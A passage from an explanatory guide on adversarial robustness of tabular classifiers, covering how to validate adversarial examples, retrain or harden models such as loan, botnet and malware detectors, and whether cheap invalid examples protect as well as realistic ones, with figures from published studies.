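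3. **Test its function.** Confirm, for example, that the loan is still large enough to be useful. Run programs only in a sandbox.
4. **Ask experts.** Ask separately whether the case looks genuine and what decision it deserves. Hide the model's decision and mix in unaltered cases to measure the experts' own error rate.

Two or more experts should judge each example, since participants in the human studies often disagreed. If there are too many examples to review, the tester can draw a random sample with one example per starting record, because a single search often returns many near-copies. If 85 of 100 sampled examples keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

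The tester should report how many examples pass each stage. In the earlier example, the model correctly rejected 80 applications. For 24 of them, the attack found a valid altered version that the model approved, a success rate of 30%. Suppose applicants could submit 20 of these altered versions, and experts would still reject 15 of those 20. The tester has then confirmed errors for 15 of the 80 applications, or about 19%.

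## Retraining a model on the examples found

An altered input that passes these checks is a confirmed model error, and the developer can use it in adversarial retraining. In published experiments with MoEvA2, retraining lowered the success rate of the same attack by less than one percentage point in some cases and by more than 99 in others.

### From attack results to training data

The procedure has five steps:

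1. **Attack the training data.** Start from training records that the model classifies correctly.
2. **Select.** Choose which of the valid adversarial examples from each start to keep.
3. **Label.** Give each one its correct class, normally that of its starting example.
4. **Mix.** Add the examples to the original training data.
5. **Refit.** Train the model again and choose a new decision threshold.

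Starting the search from training records keeps the test records unseen. An altered loan application still has the immutable features of the original. If a developer attacks test records and trains on the results, the model learns the right answers for near-copies of the records later used to measure its accuracy.

The choice of which results to use for retraining matters because one search can return dozens of near-copies. A developer who keeps 40 results from one starting example and one from another gives the first 40 times the weight of the second. Simonetto and colleagues kept one result per starting example, choosing the one for which the model was most confident of the wrong class. That result lies further inside the wrong class than one that barely crosses the threshold, so correcting it should move the boundary further.

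The developer also has to set a perturbation budget. Simonetto and colleagues let the retraining examples differ from the original records by only a quarter of the distance allowed in the later attack (0.05 versus 0.2 on the loan data). This makes the retest demanding, because the attack can produce records unlike any in the training data. A small budget may also make an alteration less likely to change the correct label.

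Wrong labels do more harm in retraining than in testing. An altered application that deserves its new decision only inflates the success rate in a test, but retraining on it with the old label teaches the model to reject a good applicant. If the original label is still correct for 85% of 4,000 examples, the other 600 enter the training data with wrong labels.

### When the model simply rejects more

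Most testers attack only the class that an attacker wants to escape, so all the new examples carry the same label. In one experiment, Simonetto and colleagues added 94,000 adversarial examples, all made from failed loans, to the loan training set of about 915,000 records. This raised the share of failed loans from 20% to about 27%.

If the new examples resembled ordinary failed loans, every applicant's predicted risk would rise. The odds of default would grow by the same factor as the number of failed loans, from 183,000 to 277,000. For an applicant with a risk of 40%:

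(0.40 / 0.60) × (277,000 / 183,000) ≈ 1.01

Odds of 1.01 correspond to a risk of just over 50%, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would now reject this applicant. The adversarial examples resemble good loans, so the extra rejections would probably mainly affect good applicants who look like them.

The attack's success rate cannot reveal this problem, because the attack never succeeds against a model that rejects every application. Accuracy on the attacked class cannot reveal it either. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, one way of hardening TabNet raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 98.4% on intensive-care patients who died, but lowered it from 67.5% to zero on failed loans. The hardened network therefore predicted repayment for every failed loan, and it may have predicted death for nearly every patient.

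A developer can move the threshold until the retrained model rejects as many good applicants as the old one did before comparing the attack's success rates on the two models. The developer can also train another model with the same number of extra failed loans, left unaltered. If that model resists the attack equally well, the adversarial examples gave no extra protection.

### Zero successes at the bank

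Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the bank's overdraft forest on 4,000 valid adversarial examples from CoEvA2. They then ran the attack once from each of 4,000 new requests. An attack on the same number of requests had succeeded 338 times before retraining, but this one never succeeded.

Zero successes in 4,000 attempts does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

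(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.075%

The rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 100, from 8.45% to at most about 0.075%. This bound applies only to CoEvA2 with the same settings, one run per request, and requests like those in the sample.

The examples were also less varied than one would expect from their number. They came from at most about 340 starting requests, or roughly 12 per request. In the successful runs, the requested overdraft had risen to the system's maximum of 100 million currency units, so the retrained forest could have blocked nearly all such examples just by learning to reject requests close to the maximum. The repeated attack would then fail even if the forest still wrongly approved overdrafts of 5,000, because CoEvA2's fitness function would keep pushing new candidates towards the maximum. Ghamizi and colleagues could have tested this by capping the amount in the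 repeated attack, but they do not report such a run.

The researchers took their starting requests for retraining from the test set. The new requests were different, but the researchers do not report whether any belonged to the same customers. If some did, the forest had already trained on altered records with a similar account history.

The researchers also don't report the retrained forest's clean accuracy, so we can't tell how many good customers it would turn away. If the 275,000 original training requests stayed in the mix, 4,000 more would add less than 1.5%, which makes a large general shift towards rejection unlikely. A smaller shift could still matter because the researchers propose running the retrained forest alongside the original and treating a request that the original approves and the retrained forest rejects as a likely attack. Two models trained on different data will also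 disagree about ordinary requests. If they disagreed in this way on 1% of 100,000 honest requests and 10 attacks arrived in the same period, at least 99% of the alarms would be false.

### Retraining on MoEvA2's examples

Simonetto and colleagues started from training data and tested two kinds of model. The table shows MoEvA2's success rate before and after retraining the models on the examples it found.

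| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network, loans | 97.48% | 85.20% |
| Network, botnets | 100% | 0.8% |
| Forest, loans | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Forest, botnets | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Forest, malware | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| Forest, phishing | 31.89% | 22.14% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the attack in two cases and barely affected it in two others. For malware, the difference was about 21 of 1,308 programs, which could be chance. The attacker can change almost all of the 24,222 malware features, so training on one successful combination of changes may leave many others available, though the researchers did not investigate this.

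After retraining, MoEvA2 succeeded for only 0.8% of the botnet records in 1,000 generations, compared with all of them before. Retraining might only have slowed the search, however, because MoEvA2 needs many generations on this data. Even against the original network, it succeeded for only 12.92% of records after 100 generations. On the loan data, MoEvA2 needed 12 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the original network and about 100 against the retrained one. A similar slowdown on the botnet data would leave a success rate of about 13% after 1,000 generations, so retraining protected the botnet network more than a slowdown of that size would. A run of 10,000 generations would better test whether the weakness remains.

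The loan forest's 3.90% may be too optimistic for a different reason. Later experiments with examples transferred from a neural network showed that MoEvA2 misses many valid adversarial examples for forests on this kind of data. Nobody tested the retrained forest on transferred examples. Simonetto and colleagues also don't report clean accuracy for any of the retrained models.

They compared MoEvA2's examples with those of C-PGD, their gradient attack, for retraining the loan network. Both retraining sets contained the same number of examples, generated from the same loans, on which both attacks succeeded.

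| Retraining examples | C-PGD success rate | MoEvA2 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| From C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| From MoEvA2 | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Retraining on MoEvA2's examples protected the model better than retraining on C-PGD's examples, even against C-PGD itself. The benefit of the C-PGD examples also shrank as the MoEvA2 attack ran for more generations. Both methods used the same starting points and the same number of examples, so the difference must lie in the examples themselves. MoEvA2 probably found records further inside the wrong class, but the researchers did not measure this.

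Retraining on more examples helped only a little. MoEvA2's success rate against the retrained network fell from 85.20% to 82.00% when retraining used all 94,000 examples that MoEvA2 could generate, about three times as many as in the comparison.

### Adding features that depend on other features

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to harden models by making the domain constraints more difficult to satisfy. They add a feature to the data that depends on two existing ones:

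fₑ = (x₁ ≥ m₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two features in the training data. The XOR makes fₑ 1 if exactly one feature is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average monthly income is 6,000. An applicant who borrows 10,000 and earns 2,800 is below both averages, so fₑ is 0. If an attack raises the stated income to 6,500, fₑ should become 1. A new constraint requires fₑ to match its formula, so a record that keeps the old value of 0 is invalid.

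The developer then trains the model on the enlarged table. To limit the number of new features, the researchers combine only the mutable features that matter most to the model's predictions. Their formula appears to select as many features as possible while keeping the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of original columns. For the loan data, this gives 5 features and 10 pairs.

The table compares MoEvA2's success rates when the model is defended by retraining, by the engineered constraints, and by both. For the loan network, retraining here uses the larger set of 94,000 examples.

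| Model and data | Retraining | Constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, loans | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Network, botnets | 0.8% | 0% | – |
| Forest, loans | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Forest, botnets | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Forest, malware | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Forest, phishing | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

The paper gives the combined result for the loan network as both 77.43% and 77.23%, a difference of eight loans in 4,000. The engineered constraints also reduced C-PGD's success rate on this network from 9.85% to zero. Simonetto and colleagues checked that models with the extra features performed about as well on clean data as models without them.

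One objection is that the lender computes fₑ from the other fields, so every real application satisfies the new constraint, whatever the applicant changes. An attack program can imitate this by recomputing fₑ after each change. The repair step in CAPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024, works the same way.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the added features and their formulas, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why the attacks did worse. The perturbation budget may explain much of the decline. All features range from 0 to 1, so changing fₑ from 0 to 1 moves a record by a distance of 1, while the budget on the loan data was only 0.2. If the distance included the added features, which the description suggests but does not state, the attack could not change any of them.

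The same calculation could account for the result on the botnet data. With 756 original features, the formula selects 19 features and forms 171 pairs. Moving one of the 19 across its average changes all 18 pairs that contain it, which adds a distance of at least

√18 ≈ 4.24

The attack had a budget of 4 and would have had to either keep all 19 features on their original side of the average or move them all across at once. That could be why its success rate fell from 100% to zero.

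C-PGD has a further problem because it projects a record back within the budget after repairing it. On the loan data, this projection would shrink a change in fₑ from 1 to at most 0.2, so the record would break the constraint again.

None of this would stop a real applicant, because raising the stated income from 5,900 to 6,100 is a small change on the form, even though it moves the record a long way in the enlarged table. A fair test would let the attack alter only the original features, recompute the added ones before each query, and measure distance on the original features alone. Some protection might remain, because the extra features also change how the model makes its decisions. Until someone runs that test, both the results for engineered constraints and the combined results are weak evidence of robustness.

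### Repeating the attack and the retraining

A retrained model can make new mistakes, so the next step is to attack it again, add the new examples to the training data and refit. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) study this loop, which ends when the attack finds nothing new. The loop works with any type of model and any attack.

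They prove that the loop provides a form of guarantee. When it ends, the training data already contains the attack's best answer to the final model for every malicious training example. The training loss therefore covers everything that the model would lose under attack, plus the loss on examples from earlier rounds. Since no loss is negative,

lowest achievable loss under attack ≤ training loss of the final model

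By making the training loss small, the developer also limits the loss under attack on the training data.

The proof assumes that the attack always finds the attacker's best option. An evolutionary search doesn't always do so, and a round that finds no new examples may simply have missed them. Li and colleagues extend the result to a simpler search with random restarts, adding a correction for the chance that it misses the best option. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the developer removes or reweights examples to restore the original class balance. A developer may therefore have to choose between the guarantee and the most direct way of preventing excessive rejections.

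In their experiments on spam and handwritten digits, the loop usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds. The retrained models did about as well as the originals on clean data, and sometimes better. The researchers also grouped similar malicious examples and attacked only the centre of each group, which shortened the process without much effect on accuracy.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, used the loop with EvadeML, the evolutionary attack on PDF files. They started each round from only 40 malicious files and tested the detector on 100 others. The original detector resisted the attack on 16% of the test files. After ten rounds, it resisted on 96% and separated clean and malicious files about as well as before.

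The attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round. Simonetto and colleagues retrained only once, so their results may understate what retraining on MoEvA2's examples can achieve. The EvadeML experiment also shows why the retest needs new starting examples. By the tenth round, EvadeML could no longer evade the detector with any of the 40 training files, but it still succeeded with 4 of the 100 test files. Tong and colleagues also found that detectors hardened this way were vulnerable to other attacks.

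*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) warns that repeated retraining can make a model worse at classifying clean data, and recommends choosing the number of rounds with that in mind. A developer can measure accuracy on clean data after every round and stop when it falls too far.

### Adversarial boosting for trees

Boosted tree models grow one tree at a time, so the loop can run once per tree. Kantchelian and colleagues generate new adversarial examples before adding each tree, an approach they call adversarial boosting. It amounts to adversarial training rather than retraining, since the examples always target the current model.

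The researchers tested the method on the model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. In each round, a fast approximate attack altered all 11,876 training images, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each, few enough that a 2 would still look like a 2. The researchers added the altered images to the originals with their correct labels, fitted the next tree to the combined set, then discarded the altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million adversarial examples but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

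The attack altered images of both digits, so the new examples did not favour either class. The retrained model misclassified 0.20% of clean test images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model. That is a difference of one image in 1,990, and the researchers had used the same test images to choose the models' settings. They also had to allow trees of up to six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate.

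The hardened model was the most robust of the eight compared, measured by the number of pixels an attacker has to change. But it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model by every other distance measured, including Euclidean distance. The training examples had a few pixels changed by any amount, and learning to resist those changes evidently made the model more vulnerable to small changes spread over many pixels. A developer who hardens a credit model against changes to two or three fields could likewise make it more sensitive to slight changes in all of them.

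Adversarial boosting also depends on a very fast attack. The attack Kantchelian and colleagues used can't keep an equation such as the instalment formula satisfied. MoEvA2 can, but it needs about 10,000 model evaluations per example, so generating 11 million examples would require more than 100 billion evaluations. Generating valid examples only every 50 or 100 trees might be feasible, though Kantchelian and colleagues did not test this.

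### Changing the context instead of the weights

Large pretrained models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL offer another place to put adversarial examples, namely the labelled records in their input, known as the context. A developer can therefore harden them without changing their weights, by altering the context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* introduces this method as adversarial in-context learning:

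1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack selected records in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
3. Replace those records with their altered versions and keep the original labels.
4. Continue with the next part, and repeat the whole process up to 20 times.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a record, so the changes don't accumulate beyond the budget. Later attacks run against a context that already contains adversarial examples, much as later rounds of retraining work on a hardened model. Because the method replaces records instead of adding them, the proportion of each class stays the same.

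The researchers compared it with adversarial fine-tuning, which generates examples in the same way but uses them to adjust the weights. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class under CAA, the attack that combines CAPGD and MoEvA2. The researchers trained both defences on CAA examples with a budget of 0.3 and ran the final attack with a budget of 0.5.

| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Altered context |
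|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Altering the context worked much better than fine-tuning in all six cases and took about as long. The researchers suggest that these models rely more on their context than on their weights when they face a new task. But the fine-tuning used a very low learning rate, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap. Some smaller neural networks remained more robust than these models after hardening. For instance, a TabTransformer trained on fresh adversarial examples kept an accuracy of 69.9% on the loan data.

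The choice of attack during hardening again made a large difference. When the researchers used only CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, to alter TabPFNv2's context on the phishing data, the model was 94.7% accurate under CAPGD but 25.9% accurate under the full CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Including the evolutionary search in the hardening raised its accuracy under the full CAA to 69.4%.

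Unlike the studies of CoEvA2 and MoEvA2 retraining, this study reports several measures of clean performance after hardening, most of which changed little. The largest decline was for TabICL on the intensive-care data, where the share of predicted deaths that were correct fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, while the share of actual deaths it predicted rose from 75.5% to 76.2%. About 86 in 1,000 patients in this data set died, so the hardened model would give roughly 20 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

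## Deciding whether cheaper, invalid examples would do

At the speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues measured on malware features, MoEvA2 would take 100 hours to produce 10,000 valid examples, while PGD would produce 10,000 invalid ones in 20 seconds. A developer can wait 100 hours for one round of retraining, but not for every pass of adversarial training, so it is worth finding out whether invalid examples would protect the model just as well.

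### Why invalid examples might be enough

PGD searches all the records within the perturbation budget, and the valid ones are among them. For the same budget,

max over valid changes δ of loss(x + δ) ≤ max over all changes δ of loss(x + δ)

A model that classifies every record within the budget correctly, including the impossible ones, must therefore classify the valid ones correctly too.

In practice, PGD may not find the worst record, and a realistic attack may exceed the budget used in training. Training on impossible records can also make a model worse on real ones. Suppose PGD lowers the instalment on a risky loan from 332.14 to 250 and changes nothing else. To reject this record, the model has to give the instalment less weight, even though a low instalment on a real loan is a good sign.

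### Botnets, text and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether invalid examples, which take less computation to generate, can harden models against realistic attacks. They used three tasks for which other researchers had published a realistic attack. For each task, they hardened one copy of the model on invalid examples and another on the same number of examples from the realistic attack, then ran the realistic attack on both.

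For botnet traffic, they compared PGD with FENCE, which changes related features together. For text, they compared DeepWordBug, which alters characters (turning "poorly" into "pKorly"), with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For malware, they compared AIMED, a realistic attack that alters program files and checks that they still work, with PGD and MoEvA2, which need less computation. MoEvA2's examples were all valid but not necessarily realisable.

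The table shows robust accuracy under the realistic attack. The last column divides the improvement from cheap examples by the improvement from realistic ones.

| Task | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
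| Text, Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% | 24% |
| Text, AG News | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
| Malware, PGD | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% | 3% |
| Malware, MoEvA2 | 76.25% | 75.75% | 95.24% | none |

None of PGD's botnet examples satisfied the constraints, yet training on them stopped *FENCE* completely. The study's discussion gives slightly lower figures, such as 99.70%, which support the same conclusion. PGD training also reduced performance on clean data less than *FENCE* training did. For the Virut botnet, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after PGD training and to 0.72 after *FENCE* training. But the AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, so the hardened networks could still raise more false alarms at the threshold in use.

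On text, training on character changes helped much less than training on synonyms, even when the character-based training ran for 20 passes instead of five. One likely reason is that the two attacks produce very different sentences. A spelling checker caught 87.4% of the successful examples from DeepWordBug, which changes characters, but only 7.31% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Training on TextFooler's examples also protected the model against PWWS, another synonym attack, raising its accuracy on the attacked film reviews from 12.22% to 27.51%.

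TextFooler's advantage may be partly an artefact of wrong labels. The human studies showed that its replacements often change the meaning of a text. If some of them also change the correct label, those texts have the wrong label in both training and testing, so a model that has learned the wrong labels scores better.

Realistic examples can also fail to harden a model. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 examples from their genetic synonym attack to the training data of a sentiment model. The new model classified nearly all of those examples correctly, but it resisted attacks on test reviews no better than the original. They generated the examples once, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new ones in each adversarial pass.

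On malware, the 0.58-point gain from PGD amounts to about six of the 1,069 test programs. Increasing the training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for PGD or MoEvA2. Satisfying the constraints was therefore not enough to make MoEvA2's examples useful against AIMED.

### Direction, size and choice of features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these results by comparing the changes that the attacks make. If u is one attack's change to a starting example and v is another's, the cosine similarity is

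(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two attacks' changes to a record is 1 when both attacks move the record in the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. For example, if one attack raises two features by 0.3 and 0.4 and the other raises them by 0.4 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.96.

They also measure what they call aggressiveness. This is the distance an attack moves a record, divided by the distance from the starting example to the nearest real record that the model correctly assigns to the target class.

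| Attacks compared | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and *FENCE*, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepWordBug and TextFooler, reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| PGD and AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |
| MoEvA2 and AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The attacks also changed different features. PGD changed every mutable botnet feature and *FENCE* only a few, but both made their largest change to the same one, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, MoEvA2 changed only features that describe byte frequencies. AIMED also changed many that describe imported functions, and 266 features changed in all of its examples. The researchers tested the forest retrained on AIMED's examples only against AIMED, so it may just have learned to recognise those 266 changes.

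The explanation is plausible, but the numbers only partly support it. Dyrmishi and colleagues call PGD and *FENCE* similarly aggressive, although *FENCE* moved the Neris records four times as far. The two text attacks, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, matched in direction and size, yet DeepWordBug, which needs less computation, brought less than a third of the benefit. The researchers point instead to variety here, because TextFooler's examples were more widely spread.

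The malware figures also appear to contain an error. MoEvA2 has a mean aggressiveness of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629.34, while AIMED has a mean of 42.26 with a standard deviation of 0. The standard deviation of 629.34 probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme programs may account for AIMED's high mean. For example, if 7 of 1,500 programs scored 9,000 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 42 and the standard deviation about 613. Such scores can occur when a malicious program has almost the same features as a harmless one, because the score is calculated by dividing by the distance between them. A typical AIMED change may therefore score far below the mean.

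Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they differed in model and hardening method as well as in attacks. The researchers used adversarial training on a neural network for botnets, fine-tuning on a language model for text, and a single round of retraining on a random forest for malware. PGD might have failed on malware because of the forest or the single round, rather than because its examples pointed in the wrong direction. Hardening one model in all three ways would help separate these causes.

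### PGD training against a constraint-aware attack

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues trained their five neural architectures on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA, which combines CAPGD and MoEvA2. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class after standard training and after PGD training.

| Model and data | No attack | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| RLN, loans | 68.3 → 69.5% | 0.0 → 63.0% |
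| VIME, loans | 67.0 → 65.5% | 2.4 → 10.4% |
| STG, loans | 66.4 → 15.6% | 53.6 → 12.1% |
| TabNet, loans | 67.4 → 0.0% | 0.4 → 0.0% |
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6 → 93.9% | 8.9 → 56.7% |
| VIME, botnets | 95.1 → 95.1% | 40.8 → 94.0% |
| TabNet, botnets | 96.1 → 0.2% | 0.0 → 0.2% |
| RLN, intensive care | 77.5 → 78.0% | 60.9 → 66.6% |

PGD training raised accuracy under CAA by more than ten points in half of the twenty combinations. The best results show that PGD examples can protect a model even when valid records must satisfy equations such as the instalment formula. The hardened RLN correctly classified 69.5% of the failed loans, and CAA then succeeded on only about 9% of those. MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85% of loans against a different network that had undergone one round of retraining on MoEvA2's examples. The networks and budgets differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of valid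 and invalid examples. But generating fresh examples throughout training, which is practical only with a fast attack, may matter more than making each one valid.

PGD training also led to equally large failures. Afterwards, TabNet classified none of the failed loans and almost none of the botnet traffic correctly, even without an attack. STG's accuracy on failed loans fell by 50.8 points. So the same attack and data can produce a strong model or a useless one, depending on the architecture. The table also doesn't show how many good loans or harmless connections the successful models would reject.

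### Adding a few rules to a cheap attack

Tong and colleagues tried to keep the speed of an attack on features while ruling out its most misleading changes. They define conserved features as yes-or-no features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking a file's malicious function. An automatic procedure found eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013, a detector of malicious PDF files, and seven among the 961 used by its successor, Hidost.

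They then retrained each detector on examples from a simple search that changes one feature at a time and doesn't build any files. One version of the search could change every feature, and the other could change all but the conserved features. The table shows the share of test files on which each detector resisted EvadeML, the evolutionary attack on real PDF files.

| Detector | Original | Feature search | Conserved features fixed | EvadeML's examples |
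|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Holding a handful of features fixed during the search recovered most or all of the benefit of real files. Choosing those features required domain knowledge, however. When a statistical method was used to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three of them were conserved. A third detector, which uses measures of a file's content, did not need any features held fixed. Retraining it on examples from ordinary feature search raised its resistance from 2% to 100%, compared with 96% for retraining on EvadeML's examples.

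The examples that took less computation also gave broader protection. MalGAN, an attack that trains a neural network to add features to malicious files, always evaded most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML's examples but never evaded those retrained with conserved features. EvadeML's examples are real files, but they represent only one way of evading a detector. Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for yes-or-no features, so the method doesn't carry over directly to features that measure amounts or rates.

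### Carrying changes through to derived features

In payment data, a fraudster controls raw fields such as the amount and time, while the model also uses features computed from them. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) change the raw fields and then update the derived features. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100, an attack that lowers that payment to 50 also lowers the hourly total to 1,150.

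Changing a payment's time is harder to handle because it alters which payments fall within each window. Recomputing every window exactly would be too slow during training, so the researchers approximate the results. For large groups, such as all of a shop's payments in a month, they look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they train regression models to predict the new values, and they drop derived features that these models predict poorly. The resulting records are close to valid but not always exact.

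Each change has a cost in points, based on interviews with fraud experts. Switching to another stolen card has a cost of 49 points out of 100, and changing the apparent location has a cost of 4. A greedy search tries the possible changes to every field, makes the best one, then repeats. The researchers replaced 5% of the fraudulent training payments with attacked versions, continued training a boosted-tree model on the modified data, and repeated this until performance stabilised.

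The dataset contained 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The performance measure covers only thresholds at which the model flags at most 1% of legitimate payments. Moderate attacks cut the original model's performance by about 30%, a loss that adversarial training largely prevented. The strongest attacks reduced the original model to random guessing. However, adversarial training made the models perform 4% to 7% worse on clean data.

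These results show that a developer can make nearly valid examples fast enough for repeated training. Melo and colleagues did not train a comparison model on arbitrary changes to the derived features, so it is unclear whether the updates were necessary.

### Later evidence from malware detectors

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out when hardening works. They used two realistic attacks on apps, PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which uses none. They compared these with the gradient attacks PGD and JSMA, which do not ensure that the result could be a real app.

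The table shows how much robust accuracy neural networks gained from hardening, in percentage points. The perturbation budgets differ somewhat between rows.

| Features | Training examples | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| 10,000 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| 379 | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| 379 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
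| 379 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With 10,000 features, PK-Greedy's examples protected the network against PK-Greedy and almost nothing else, while the unrealistic JSMA examples helped against both attacks. With 379 features, EvadeDroid's examples gave the best protection against both. Bostani and colleagues found that hardening works better when the training examples change the same features as the later attack, which agrees with part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation.

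The two groups reach different conclusions about whether adding more unrealistic examples helps. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number doesn't help, a larger number never will. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks often became more robust as the share of such examples grew. Both findings can hold, because the random forest malware detector gained almost nothing from its first 1,500 examples, while the neural networks already gained from a small share.

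Training on unrealistic examples also harmed simple models more. On the 379 features, PGD training lowered a linear model's F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 71.3% to 51.8%. Training on PK-Greedy's examples lowered it only to 70.9%. The neural network lost at most about 1.5 points in either case. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied detectors that process a program's raw bytes. According to Bostani and colleagues, that study found that unrealistic examples could provide robustness but significantly reduced performance on unmodified programs.

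Realistic malware examples remain slow to generate. Altering one app took more than 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by calculating in advance how each available edit changes the features, but a single pass of training with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours.

A realistic attack must also be strong to be useful for hardening. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attack program to choose edits to Android apps. Hardening a detector on its examples cut the success rates of this attack and an older one to below 17%. Hardening on the older attack's examples instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new attack. Both attacks used the same set of edits, so the difference came from how they chose among them. The protection weakened when attackers could make edits not used in training.

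Another recent attack uses language models to choose which features to change. It succeeded up to 97% of the time before hardening, and adversarial training reduced its success rate by more than 30% on average, according to *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025). A 30% reduction from 97% would still leave the attack succeeding about two times in three.

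Sometimes a developer can avoid adversarial examples. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built a detector whose malware score can't fall when an app gains features. Five families of attacks that only add content never evaded it. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise content. A lender could apply the same principle where it's clear which way a feature should affect the prediction, for example by requiring that a larger loan never lowers the predicted risk, all else being equal.

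### A procedure for choosing

The evidence doesn't favour one kind of example for every model, so a small trial is safer than a general rule.

1. Estimate the cost of valid examples. At 36 seconds each, 1,000 take ten hours. If that is enough for the planned retraining, use them and skip the remaining steps.
2. Improve the cheap attack where this takes little effort. Hold immutable and conserved features fixed, and recompute features that follow from a formula.
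3. Run the cheap attack and a valid attack from the same 200 training records. Compare which features change most, in which direction and by how much. If the valid attack relies on features that the cheap one barely touches, or moves records beyond its budget, the cheap examples will probably help less.
4. Harden two copies of the model by the same method, one on each kind of example. Use equal numbers of examples, and set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on clean data. Discard any copy that has become much worse at its ordinary task.
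5. Run the valid attack afresh on both copies, starting from records that played no part in training. Then calculate the share of the benefit that the cheap examples achieved:

   (robust accuracy with cheap examples − original) / (robust accuracy with valid examples − original)

If robust accuracy rises from 30% to 72% with invalid examples and to 80% with valid ones, the invalid examples achieve 42 / 50, or 84%, of the gain from valid ones. With only 200 test records per copy of the model, the gap between 72% and 80% could be due to chance. If the share is high, it is better to use the time saved to generate fresh invalid examples throughout training. If it is low, it is better to spend the time on valid examples, preferably from more than one attack, since a model trained on one realistic attack may have no defence against another.

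## Testing the hardened model

A hardened model usually classifies the adversarial examples it was trained on correctly, so retesting it on them shows little about its robustness. For example, the sentiment model of Alzantot and colleagues classified its training examples correctly but resisted new attacks no better than before retraining. A useful retest has to find new examples, using an attack at least as strong as the one that generated the training data.

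### The retest in order

1. Attack the hardened model afresh, and run the identical attack on the original model for comparison.
2. Start from records that played no part in training, tuning or retraining.
3. Allow a larger distance and a longer search than the developer used for hardening.
4. Add attacks of another kind.
5. Measure accuracy on unaltered data, and count the legitimate cases that the model now rejects.

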